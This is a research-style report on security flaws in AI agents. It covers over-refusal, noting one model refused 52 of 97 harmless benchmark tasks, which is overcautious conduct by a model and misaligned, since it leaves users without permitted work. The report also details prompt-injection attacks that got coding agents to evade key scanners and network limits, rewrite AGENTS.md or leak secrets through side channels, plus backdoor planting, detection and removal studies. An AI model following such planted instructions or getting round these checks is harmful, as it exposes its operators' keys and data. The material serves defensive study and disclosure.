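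**GitHub.** Copilot's coding agent was the best defended. GitHub removed keys from the environment where the agent runs commands, scanned its work for anything that looked like a key, and limited which sites it could contact. The attack began with an issue containing a hidden comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the model receives. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but would see only an innocent request.

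Guan got past all three defences. GitHub had removed the keys from one process but left them in its parent process, where the agent could still read them. Encoding the keys as different characters hid them from the scanner. The agent then saved four encoded keys in its own pull request, which the network limits allowed because GitHub was an approved site.

GitHub closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with GitHub's own filtering code, reconstructed from the published program, which showed that the company had meant to prevent this. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but still called the problem an architectural limitation. Its plans for Actions that month included tighter control over which programs receive which keys and a firewall for outgoing traffic, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

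The three attacks required both a model that followed instructions from outsiders and a harness that gave it keys and a way to publish them. Guan emphasizes the harness more. He argues that a review agent has to read text from outsiders, so the sensible fix is to give it only the tools and keys its job requires.

The number of exposed repositories is unknown. By default, GitHub withholds keys when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project, so an attack by that route works only if maintainers have changed this setting. Guan says such repositories exist but doesn't give a number.

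None of the three companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory when Guan published in April 2026. He told Lyons he knew that some users were still running vulnerable versions and might never learn of the problem.

GitHub has had a similar problem in a newer product, Agentic Workflows. In *GitLost*, a post for the company Noma Security, Levi described how an outsider with no account in an organisation could post an issue in its public repository and make Agentic Workflows leak data from its private ones. All three of Willison's conditions for data theft were present.

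### The Novee findings: what the harness treats as safe

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, attacked the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories with the default settings, so the results could not be blamed on a customer's carelessness. He disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and demonstrated them at the Black Hat security conference in August.

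Claude Code's GitHub action starts work when someone mentions it in an issue. No person approves its commands, so Anthropic decided in advance which commands were safe and ran 23 checks on them. Meged found a permitted command with an option that names another program to run. The checks treated the program's name as harmless text, but the command ran the program, which gave him control of the machine and its keys.

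After Anthropic removed the agent's general access to the command line, Meged switched to commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read files. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, Anthropic first replied that reading files this way was outside its threat model (the set of attacks the product is meant to resist). Meged then showed that a reporting feature would publish what the agent had read, and Anthropic blocked that route too.

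Meged's last method used the agent's permission to fetch pages from approved sites, including Hugging Face, which publicly shows each model's download count. By steering which models the agent requested, he could read a secret from those counts. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316. The company paid a bounty in every round, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. Microsoft's threat researchers separately found that the same action could expose keys when it processed untrusted content.

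Google's repository used Gemini CLI to sort new issues, which any GitHub user can open. As with Copilot, the harness had removed the keys from the process that ran the agent's commands but left them in the parent process. Google's documentation also recommended listing the few commands the agent could run. In the mode that approves every action automatically, however, the harness ignored which commands were listed, so an operator who allowed only a command for printing text had allowed all commands.

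GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which uses Google's description, rates the problem 10.0, the maximum. Google published it on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post and three months before Novee's announcement. It credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security but doesn't mention Guan's group, so it seems to come from separate reports. Besides the ignored list, it covers a flaw that can be exploited without the model. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. An outsider could therefore put a malicious settings file in a pull request and run code on the machine before the model read anything.

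Version 0.39.1 fixed both problems. Most users of the GitHub action received it automatically, since the action fetches the latest version by default. But Google had also changed which folders the program trusts, so users had to review their set-ups, and Google warned that some might stop working without an error message. This was a much larger change than the extra warnings Google had added after Guan's report.

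OpenAI's case involved two runs of its Codex agent in one shared folder. The first run classified an issue written by a stranger, and the second applied a label with a key that let it change the repository. Codex reads instructions from a file called AGENTS.md at the start of every run. Meged got the first run to write his instructions into that file, and the second run followed them as if the project's owner had written them. A check between the two runs covered only the classification, which was fine, so it didn't detect the change to AGENTS.md.

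Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that OpenAI split the work into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Other organisations that had built similar two-stage workflows had to change them. Underhill's comparison of the three vendors lists a CVE for Anthropic and a severity score for Google, but neither for OpenAI.

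Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in how each harness decided what to trust. All three vendors responded by changing the harness, which supports his view. But most of his attacks began with a model following instructions planted by an outsider, so a model that reliably ignored such text would have stopped them. The clearest exception is the settings-file flaw in Gemini CLI.

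### Why some findings received identifiers

| Finding | Where the fault lay | What the vendor changed | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Model and harness | Copilot, on Microsoft's servers | June 2025 |
| Semantic Kernel search | Framework code | New version | February 2026 |
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | Model and harness | One command blocked, documentation updated | None at publication |
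| Gemini CLI Action (Guan) | Model and harness | Warnings added to the model's instructions | None at publication |
| Copilot coding agent (Guan) | Model and harness | Further restrictions planned | None at publication |
| Claude Code action (Novee) | Mostly harness | Several patches | After the later patches |
| Gemini CLI (Novee) | Mostly harness | New version and new trust rules | June 2026, two months after the advisory |
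| Codex workflow (Novee) | Mostly harness | OpenAI's own workflow | None in Underhill's comparison |

A better predictor of the last column than severity is whether the vendor could point to a mistake in its code and a version that corrected it, as Microsoft could with Semantic Kernel and Google with Gemini CLI. The same pattern holds for Anthropic's Git MCP server, a tool that lets agents work with code repositories, which had three CVEs according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic scored Guan's finding 9.4 but issued no CVE for it.

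EchoLeak doesn't fit, since it had no version number and depended on the model following instructions in an email. It received a CVE because Microsoft chose to treat it as a vulnerability. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, treated a comparable theft through Copilot's coding agent as a limitation of the design. The outcome therefore seems to depend largely on who handles the report, although the programme's rules, covered in a later section, make it more predictable than these two cases suggest.

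Anthropic could defend its decision not to issue a CVE for the review tool. The documentation tells people not to use the tool on untrusted pull requests, and a product that fails outside its stated limits isn't necessarily defective. A CVE that named a fixed version might even mislead users, because Guan thinks a modified attack would still work. But Anthropic updated that part of the documentation in response to his report, and people who had already installed the tool had little reason to read it again. Scanners also had no advisory to check installed versions against. Upgrading doesn't recover a stolen key, and a CVE would have prompted maintainers to ask whether theirs had already been taken, a question Microsoft helped its Semantic Kernel users answer.

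Even when a vendor files a CVE, the entry can leave out the model's role in the attack. CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), which Google filed on 24 June as CVE-2026-12537, describes only the malicious settings file. Gemini CLI also ignored its command list, a flaw that attackers exploit through prompt injection, but only the April advisory mentions this. Version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws, so a scanner that uses the CVE still flags the right installations. However, a search of CVE descriptions for prompt injection flaws would miss this one.

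### Evidence of use by criminals

Researchers demonstrated every attack described so far, and public records show no criminal use of the ones vendors have assessed. Microsoft says nobody used EchoLeak to obtain customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2026-12537 on the day Google published it. That entry doesn't cover any later exploitation, and it concerns the settings file more than the model.

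404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that hackers planted malware in Microsoft's GitHub repositories, and that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of them while it investigated. Researchers found that the malware would steal a developer's passwords and keys when the developer opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI.

This was a real attack, but it isn't necessarily tool-use exploitation. Opening a project in a coding tool can start malware either because the model follows instructions in the files or because the harness loads a settings file that launches a program, as Gemini CLI did before it was fixed. In the settings-file case, the attacker uses an AI product to deliver ordinary malware without having to influence the model. The developer can lose their keys either way, but the cause matters for deciding what to fix.

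The Next Web describes a more direct case, in which attackers altered the memory of a company's purchasing agent so that it acted as if it could approve orders of up to $500,000, when its real limit was $10,000. The agent then reportedly approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. Memory poisoning could cause this kind of loss, but the article names neither the company nor the date and gives no source that would let readers check the account, so it is weak evidence. The article also reports that attackers are already exploiting such flaws, but does not identify the flaws.

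Other examples are demonstrations or audits. Miggo Security hid instructions for Gemini in calendar invitations in January 2026, and an attack called Reprompt took over Microsoft Copilot sessions a few days later. A review of 78 studies found that every coding agent tested was vulnerable, and that attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. An audit of nearly 4,000 add-on skills for agents on the ClawHub marketplace found that more than a third of the skills had at least one security flaw and 13.4% had critical problems. Some flaws may be programmers' mistakes, so these figures measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

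Some thefts of this kind would be easy to miss. After taking the keys from Claude Code Security Review, an attacker could change the pull request's title back to something like "fix typo", close it and delete the agent's comment. The keys also appeared in the GitHub Actions log, which maintainers rarely read. An attacker who copied them from there would leave no visible trace in the pull request.

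## Why both classes are hard to detect, reproduce and repair

In the cases above, vendors could usually repair the harness, but Anthropic and GitHub each left part of the problem unfixed as a limit of the product's design. The usual explanation is that poisoned models and misdirected agents are fundamentally different from conventional flaws, for four reasons: nobody can point to a faulty line of code, an attack succeeds only some of the time, ordinary testing misses the flaw, and no patch removes it completely. All four are true to some extent, but some apply much more to poisoning than to tool-use exploitation, and some also apply to conventional flaws.

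### Pointing to the fault

David C thinks it is misleading to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, as security engineers often do. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a command to the site's database. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. If a programmer forgot to use one, an engineer can find the line of code and correct it. A language model doesn't separate commands from other text, as described earlier, so it has no equivalent line to correct.

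That is true of the model, but an agent also contains ordinary code. In most of the Novee findings, an engineer could point to the mistake, such as a check that treated a program's name as harmless text. So for tool-use exploitation, the claim is often false of the product as a whole.

A backdoor is spread over a model's weights, but researchers can partly locate it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Removing other features, from the channel that carries information between layers, suppressed the switch. The method compares prompts with and without the trigger, so using it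 requires already knowing the trigger.

### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a 1% attack this is 2.996 ÷ 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, or 299 attempts.

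| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed to see it once, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A vendor who tries an attack once and sees it fail has learned almost nothing if the attack is reported to work 1% of the time, because a single attempt would fail 99 times in 100 even if the report were correct. An attacker who sends 299 hostile emails to different companies, each with a 1% chance of working, will very probably succeed at least once.

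Checking a repair takes more work than finding the flaw. To show that a change had cut an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.5%, a vendor would need about 4,700 attempts on each version, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

Testers also have to vary their prompts. The rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest model succeeded on 1.8% of tries, but nearly all the successes came from a tenth of the prompts. A tester who knew the trigger would have a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work by trying it once on each of 165 different prompts, but would probably not see it work by repeating one prompt 165 times.

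Conventional software flaws can also be hard to trigger reliably. In a race condition, a program fails only when two operations happen to overlap, and researchers demonstrate such flaws by repeating the attempt until it works. A script can make 299 attempts on an email assistant in much the same way, so randomness by itself mostly means that more attempts are needed.

Knowing which attacks to try is harder. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark in which an agent does office, messaging, banking and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker has planted. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a test on ten of its tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner, and the planted text is in the subject line of the friend's payment. AgentDojo's own attack text, which poses as an important message from the user, failed in all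 40 runs on every model. All the models were most likely to act on a plainer text, an instruction from somebody other than the user. A team that ran only AgentDojo's attack, even thousands of times, would have concluded that its agent was safe.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testers can check whether an agent follows instructions in hostile emails by sending it some. A backdoor is much harder to test for because only the attacker knows the trigger.

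Poisoning is hard to detect with ordinary benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned agents produced exactly the correct command on 11.5% of command-line tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. In *SilentCall*, the trigger causes a hidden tool call but doesn't change the model's visible answer.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, along with clean versions for comparison, to study how well defenders can find backdoors. Scores on the four benchmarks they used shifted by about 2.5% or less on average, but scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%. TruthfulQA scores fell in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models trained to be negative about a subject. The researchers suggest that defenders could watch for such shifts, but they measured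 each shift against a clean model trained on otherwise identical data, which a company that downloads a stranger's model rarely has.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Defenders who have a model's weights can search for the trigger directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three behaviors of backdoored models.

- They memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. If a user sends the special markers that normally open a chat and nothing else, the model often reproduces fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
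- They process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much less random once it appears.
- They respond to approximate triggers. A model trained to react to a whole word may also react to the first half of it.

The scanner collects the fragments that the model reproduces, picks out strings that stand out, and ranks them as likely triggers by scoring each one against these behaviors. It needs no training and no advance knowledge of the trigger or the backdoor's effect.

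*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the arithmetic above, that result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of about 20%, which would matter to a site that hosted thousands of models. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the output differs each time. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the scanner can't examine a model that its developer offers only as an online service.

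Hughes and colleagues tried a cruder search. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data and a clean model for comparison. They took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, added each to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one.

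The test was favourable because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidate tokens. The method also works only for short triggers. Testing each model took about 3.6 million runs, and a two-token trigger from the same list would have meant 576 million candidates. Some models were so easy to manipulate that the trigger didn't stand out. In one, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, and in another the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reasonably say that a defender should distrust such a model anyway. They could filter out most of the false positives by also measuring how far each token weakened the model's internal tendency to refuse.

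Backdoors tied to a topic are the hardest to find this way. In one set of models, the trigger was any mention of a named person, so there was no odd string to find. Another set, trained to react to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, reacted just as strongly to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. This might make a backdoor easier to notice, since many more users would trigger it.

It may be possible to identify a backdoor trigger from a model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculated a statistic from the weights that ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The experiments used two small models, each with well under a billion parameters. When Khilar penalised models during training for leaving this trace, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still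 ranked first in some individual part of the weights in all eight models trained this way.

Finding phrases close to the trigger can also be useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, when tested on a model with a backdoor for the word "deployment", ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search. Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave, without looking for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors of this kind scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well they separate this state from normal operation, in models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

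### Keeping poison out of the data

Developers would prefer to remove poison before training, but filtering and rewriting tend to let through poison written as ordinary prose, as described earlier.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filtering of fine-tuning data against poison with no visible sign of its purpose. They told a model to love the United Kingdom and answer briefly, and had it respond to the 52,000 ordinary requests in a public training set. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for British things. GPT-5.1-mini then read each remaining answer three times, and they deleted any in which it detected the slightest pro-British feeling. The surviving answers looked like examples of brevity, such as a temperature conversion that gave only the number. Models trained on them still named the United Kingdom as a favourite far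 more often than models trained on clean answers, which almost never did.

The researchers then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. In one test they told GPT-5.1-mini exactly how the attack worked and had it filter the data again, and in another they had it rewrite every answer. None of the 11 defences reliably stopped the attack. Questioning the finished models sometimes revealed that somebody had tampered with them, but this worked less well when the preference appeared only after a password.

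Mixing data from many sources gives a developer some protection. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased model, and the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. For the backdoors in the previous experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar difficulty detecting poisoned examples in data that many people contribute. It tested three methods for spotting unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most set-ups caught none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

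A developer whose filters can't recognise poison can still record where every document came from. With these provenance records, a developer who learned that a contractor was dishonest could remove all of that contractor's work. Few outsiders can trace the data this way, because developers often conceal their training data, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that tie a model to the data and rules its developer says were used, so that a customer could check the claim without seeing the data. But a proof that a model learned from a particular copy of Wikipedia doesn't show whether someone had tampered with that copy.

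It is also difficult to trace a bad output back to the examples that caused it. *DebugLM* (2026) describes the existing techniques as compute-intensive, approximate, and unstable when a model goes through several stages of training. It proposes labeling groups of training data so that the model learns to report which group an answer came from. This would help most after somebody has noticed the bad output.

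### Removing a backdoor

The dependable way to remove poison is to train again without it. This is affordable when the poison is in a small fine-tuning set, since the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat a short stage. If the poison is in the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat the most expensive stage and everything after it. A developer who saved a snapshot from before the poison could resume from there, but if the poisoned documents were scattered at random through the data, even an early snapshot will have been trained on some of them. In either case, the developer has to know which documents to leave out. The retrained model will also differ from the old one in many small ways, so its users have to test their applications again.

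Developers would therefore like to clean the existing model. Microsoft notes that, in earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one that disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke bad behaviour, then trains that behaviour away without needing the trigger. The paper concludes that such methods reduce the risk but can't certify that a model is clean.

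*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tried to displace an unknown backdoor by planting a harmless one with a known trigger. In 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the model to forget the harmless backdoor then removed almost all the others. When a model had up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. However, clearing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 that shared a model with it. A developer who used this method on a suspect model would still need a way to tell whether it had worked.

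Hughes and colleagues tried cutting parts out of the model, on the theory that a backdoor takes up less of the model than general ability does. Removing half the attention heads, the components that relate one word to another, cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to about 10%, while the model kept about three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. When they removed 90% of the model, its knowledge score fell to the level of guessing, but the success rate of backdoors that made its tone negative rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

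### Teaching models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can reduce tool-use exploitation by training a model to give less weight to instructions in emails and web pages. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, attack success fell from 4.24% to 0.91% after fine-tuning, then to zero after preference training. The trained models also completed slightly more of the users' tasks than the original.

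In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured how well newer models resist attacks without any other defence. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent assigns work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, which puts its true rate on these attacks below about 0.4%.

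These figures apply only to this set of attacks. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests with poisoned tools, described earlier, Claude Fable 5 instead resisted far better than GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks when there was no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with prompt injection and became cautious. If so, its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves in an ordinary office.

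Developers can also use a classifier to screen text before the model reads it, but a classifier did not stop EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Another defence is to mark untrusted passages so that the model can recognise them. David C recommends marking to make attacks harder, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

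Developers usually test such defences against attacks written beforehand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

### Permissions and confirmation

A harness can also limit the damage when the model does follow a planted instruction. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't change the company's bank details, because the stranger couldn't. The rule applies the principle of least privilege, which long predates language models, and it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Applied strictly, it would also stop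 the assistant from doing much with the email, including some things its owner wants.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that treats every tool call from the model as a proposal. The harness checks the proposal against the permissions in force, asks the user for confirmation where the rules require it, and records what happened so that somebody can replay the session later. Jin and colleagues say that this gives no formal guarantee of safety.

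Confirmation works best when requests are rare and show exactly what will change. A request to replace the company's account number would alert most owners, but an owner asked to approve forty routine steps a day will probably start approving them without reading. Some attacks also look harmless at the moment of approval, as when a GitHub maintainer assigned Copilot an issue containing a comment that was invisible on the page.

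Records may also reveal an attack before it succeeds. Attackers usually need several tries to get an attack working, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls.

### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works. In the invoice attack, CaMeL would work roughly as follows.

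1. The owner asks the assistant to chase unpaid invoices. The request goes to a privileged model, which can't see any emails.
2. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches the mail, extracts each customer's name and debt, and sends the reminders.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs information from the text of an email, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the values the program asked for.
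4. The attacker's note about a new bank account reaches only the quarantined model. It may fool that model into returning a wrong name or amount, but the program contains no step for changing bank details, and nothing in the email can add one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add new ones. The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker words the email, because it doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack. A mistake in the interpreter could break the guarantee, but that would be a conventional flaw that an engineer could patch.

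The attacker might still supply a false value to a step that belongs in the plan. If the owner had asked the assistant to update the bank details from the accountant's latest email, a forged email could provide the wrong number. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the developer's rules, such as one that forbids taking account numbers from email. How well this protects the owner depends on how good those rules are.

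The trusted information also includes the tool descriptions. The privileged model has to read these to write its plan, so a poisoned description could influence the plan from the start. CaMeL protects against hostile tool results, but developers have to vet the tools separately.

The guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked such a system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned and sent the extra email. The researchers proved that this can happen in any such system if even one tool returns untrusted text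 and agents may freely pass results on. They then designed a version that sends instructions and data between agents separately. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent on its own, and 0% with the new version.

### What the separation costs

An agent that has to plan before it reads anything completes fewer tasks. On a benchmark of multi-step professional work, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Passing data separately between agents reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about values, so adding them would probably reduce completion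 further.

Other tests found larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. In *SPA* (2026), which studies a similar design, rules on where values could go cut task completion from 53% to 29%, while attack success fell only from 0.4% to zero. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. The results depend heavily on the model and how well the tools are documented.

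Documentation matters because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool to get reasonable results. Developers only need to write these descriptions once, and stronger models write better plans, so this burden will probably keep shrinking. A limitation that is harder to remove appears when a user tells the agent to do whatever the client's email asks. The necessary steps are then in the untrusted text, so a plan written beforehand can't include them.

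Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested the design on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plans have to cover every pop-up and error in advance, and they averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that the agent never used. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest unprotected ones.

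An agent that follows a plan made in advance is still open to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which an attacker makes the agent take a branch already in its plan. A web plan will usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertiser can design an advert to look like a cookie notice. The agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. No simple rule about values prevents this, because what a click does depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check, but they expect such defences to fail some of the time.

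An automatic checker can catch some unsafe plans before they run. *CaMeLoT* translates a plan into a form that lets the checker examine every possible path through it. For example, a security team might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks this rule, the checker returns that path, and the model uses it to rewrite the plan.

### What the lack of a complete patch means

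David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fix SQL injection. That is a real difference, but a complete fix has never been the normal standard in security. Companies can't stop every employee from choosing a weak password or believing a phishing email, so they require a second proof of identity, limit what each account can do and watch for unusual logins. They can also eliminate particular attacks. For example, a hardware security key responds only to the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake one still can't hand over a usable login.

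An agent's designers can remove attack paths in the same way. Whatever its model outputs, an assistant that can't change bank details is immune to the invoice attack, and one that can't contact outside addresses can't send data to them. These repairs are as definite as a patch, and a tester can confirm most of them in one attempt rather than 299. SQL injection took a long time to bring under control even though the fix was known. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies keep adding language models to their products without designing for this problem. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

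The comparison with phishing is weaker for poisoned models. A company knows that its employees can be fooled and plans for it, but it has no particular reason to suspect that its model has a backdoor. The strongest defence for agents also depends on the planning model being sound, and Foerster and colleagues state that their attacker can't modify it. If that model had the backdoor that Hu and colleagues triggered with ordinary file paths, the user's own request could contain the trigger, and the model would write the attacker's command into the plan. The interpreter would then run the command as a trusted step, unless the developer had also forbidden plans that download and run a script.

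## How vulnerability lists and severity scores treat the two classes

A company that can't fully repair a flaw still needs to know that it exists and how urgent it is. For the ChromaDB flaw described at the start, this information came from three separate systems. CWE provided a name for the type of mistake, the CVE programme assigned the flaw a number, and CVSS provided a severity score.

People who debate whether AI flaws fit these systems often confuse the systems with one another. The CVE programme is a register of individual flaws, but *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), an article by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes it as a taxonomy and places poisoning outside it. Poisoning can be a well-known type of attack even if no poisoned model ever gets a CVE number.

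### Names for the two attacks

NIST, the US standards agency, names both attacks in AI 100-2, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI. For generative AI, the taxonomy lists data poisoning under supply chain attacks and has a separate heading for indirect prompt injection, the usual way of making an agent act against its user.

OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes lists of security risks, covers the same problems under different headings. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* concerns the manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data. It cites both methods that Carlini and colleagues described, buying expired domains and timing edits to Wikipedia. The 2025 list ranks prompt injection first and also includes excessive agency, which means giving an application more tools or permissions than is safe.

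OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications on 3 August, drawing on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, excessive agency has risen from sixth to third, and poisoning has slipped from fourth to fifth. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, says in OWASP's (2026) announcement that this is the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. The new ranking of poisoning should be read with caution, because victims rarely notice a backdoor and incident data will therefore tend to understate it.

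OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents in December of that year, with contributions from more than 100 researchers. Its headings include agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems, including poisoning. Its *Updates* (2025) records that "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name fits an attacker who uses a tool that works as intended, while the old one suggested that something was wrong with the plugin. The same update added a technique for stealing data through an agent's tool calls and another for finding out which tools an agent has.

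CWE has the largest gap, probably because it catalogues developers' mistakes, and a developer who trains on poisoned data may not have made an obvious one. In April 2026 CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* had four entries, none of which covered poisoned training data. They covered inputs altered to fool a recognition system, unchecked output from generative models, insecure settings for running a model, and the way products build their prompts. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced 16 more weaknesses of all kinds in October, along with a way to record the phase of AI development at which a weakness arises.

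CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the data from the developer's instructions. It lists training among the stages that can introduce the weakness, but the training mistake it covers is failing to prepare a model for hostile input.

| List | What it catalogues | Training data poisoning | Tool-use exploitation |
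|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacks | Data poisoning, under supply chain attacks | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP, language model applications (2026) | Risks | Data and model poisoning | Prompt injection; excessive agency |
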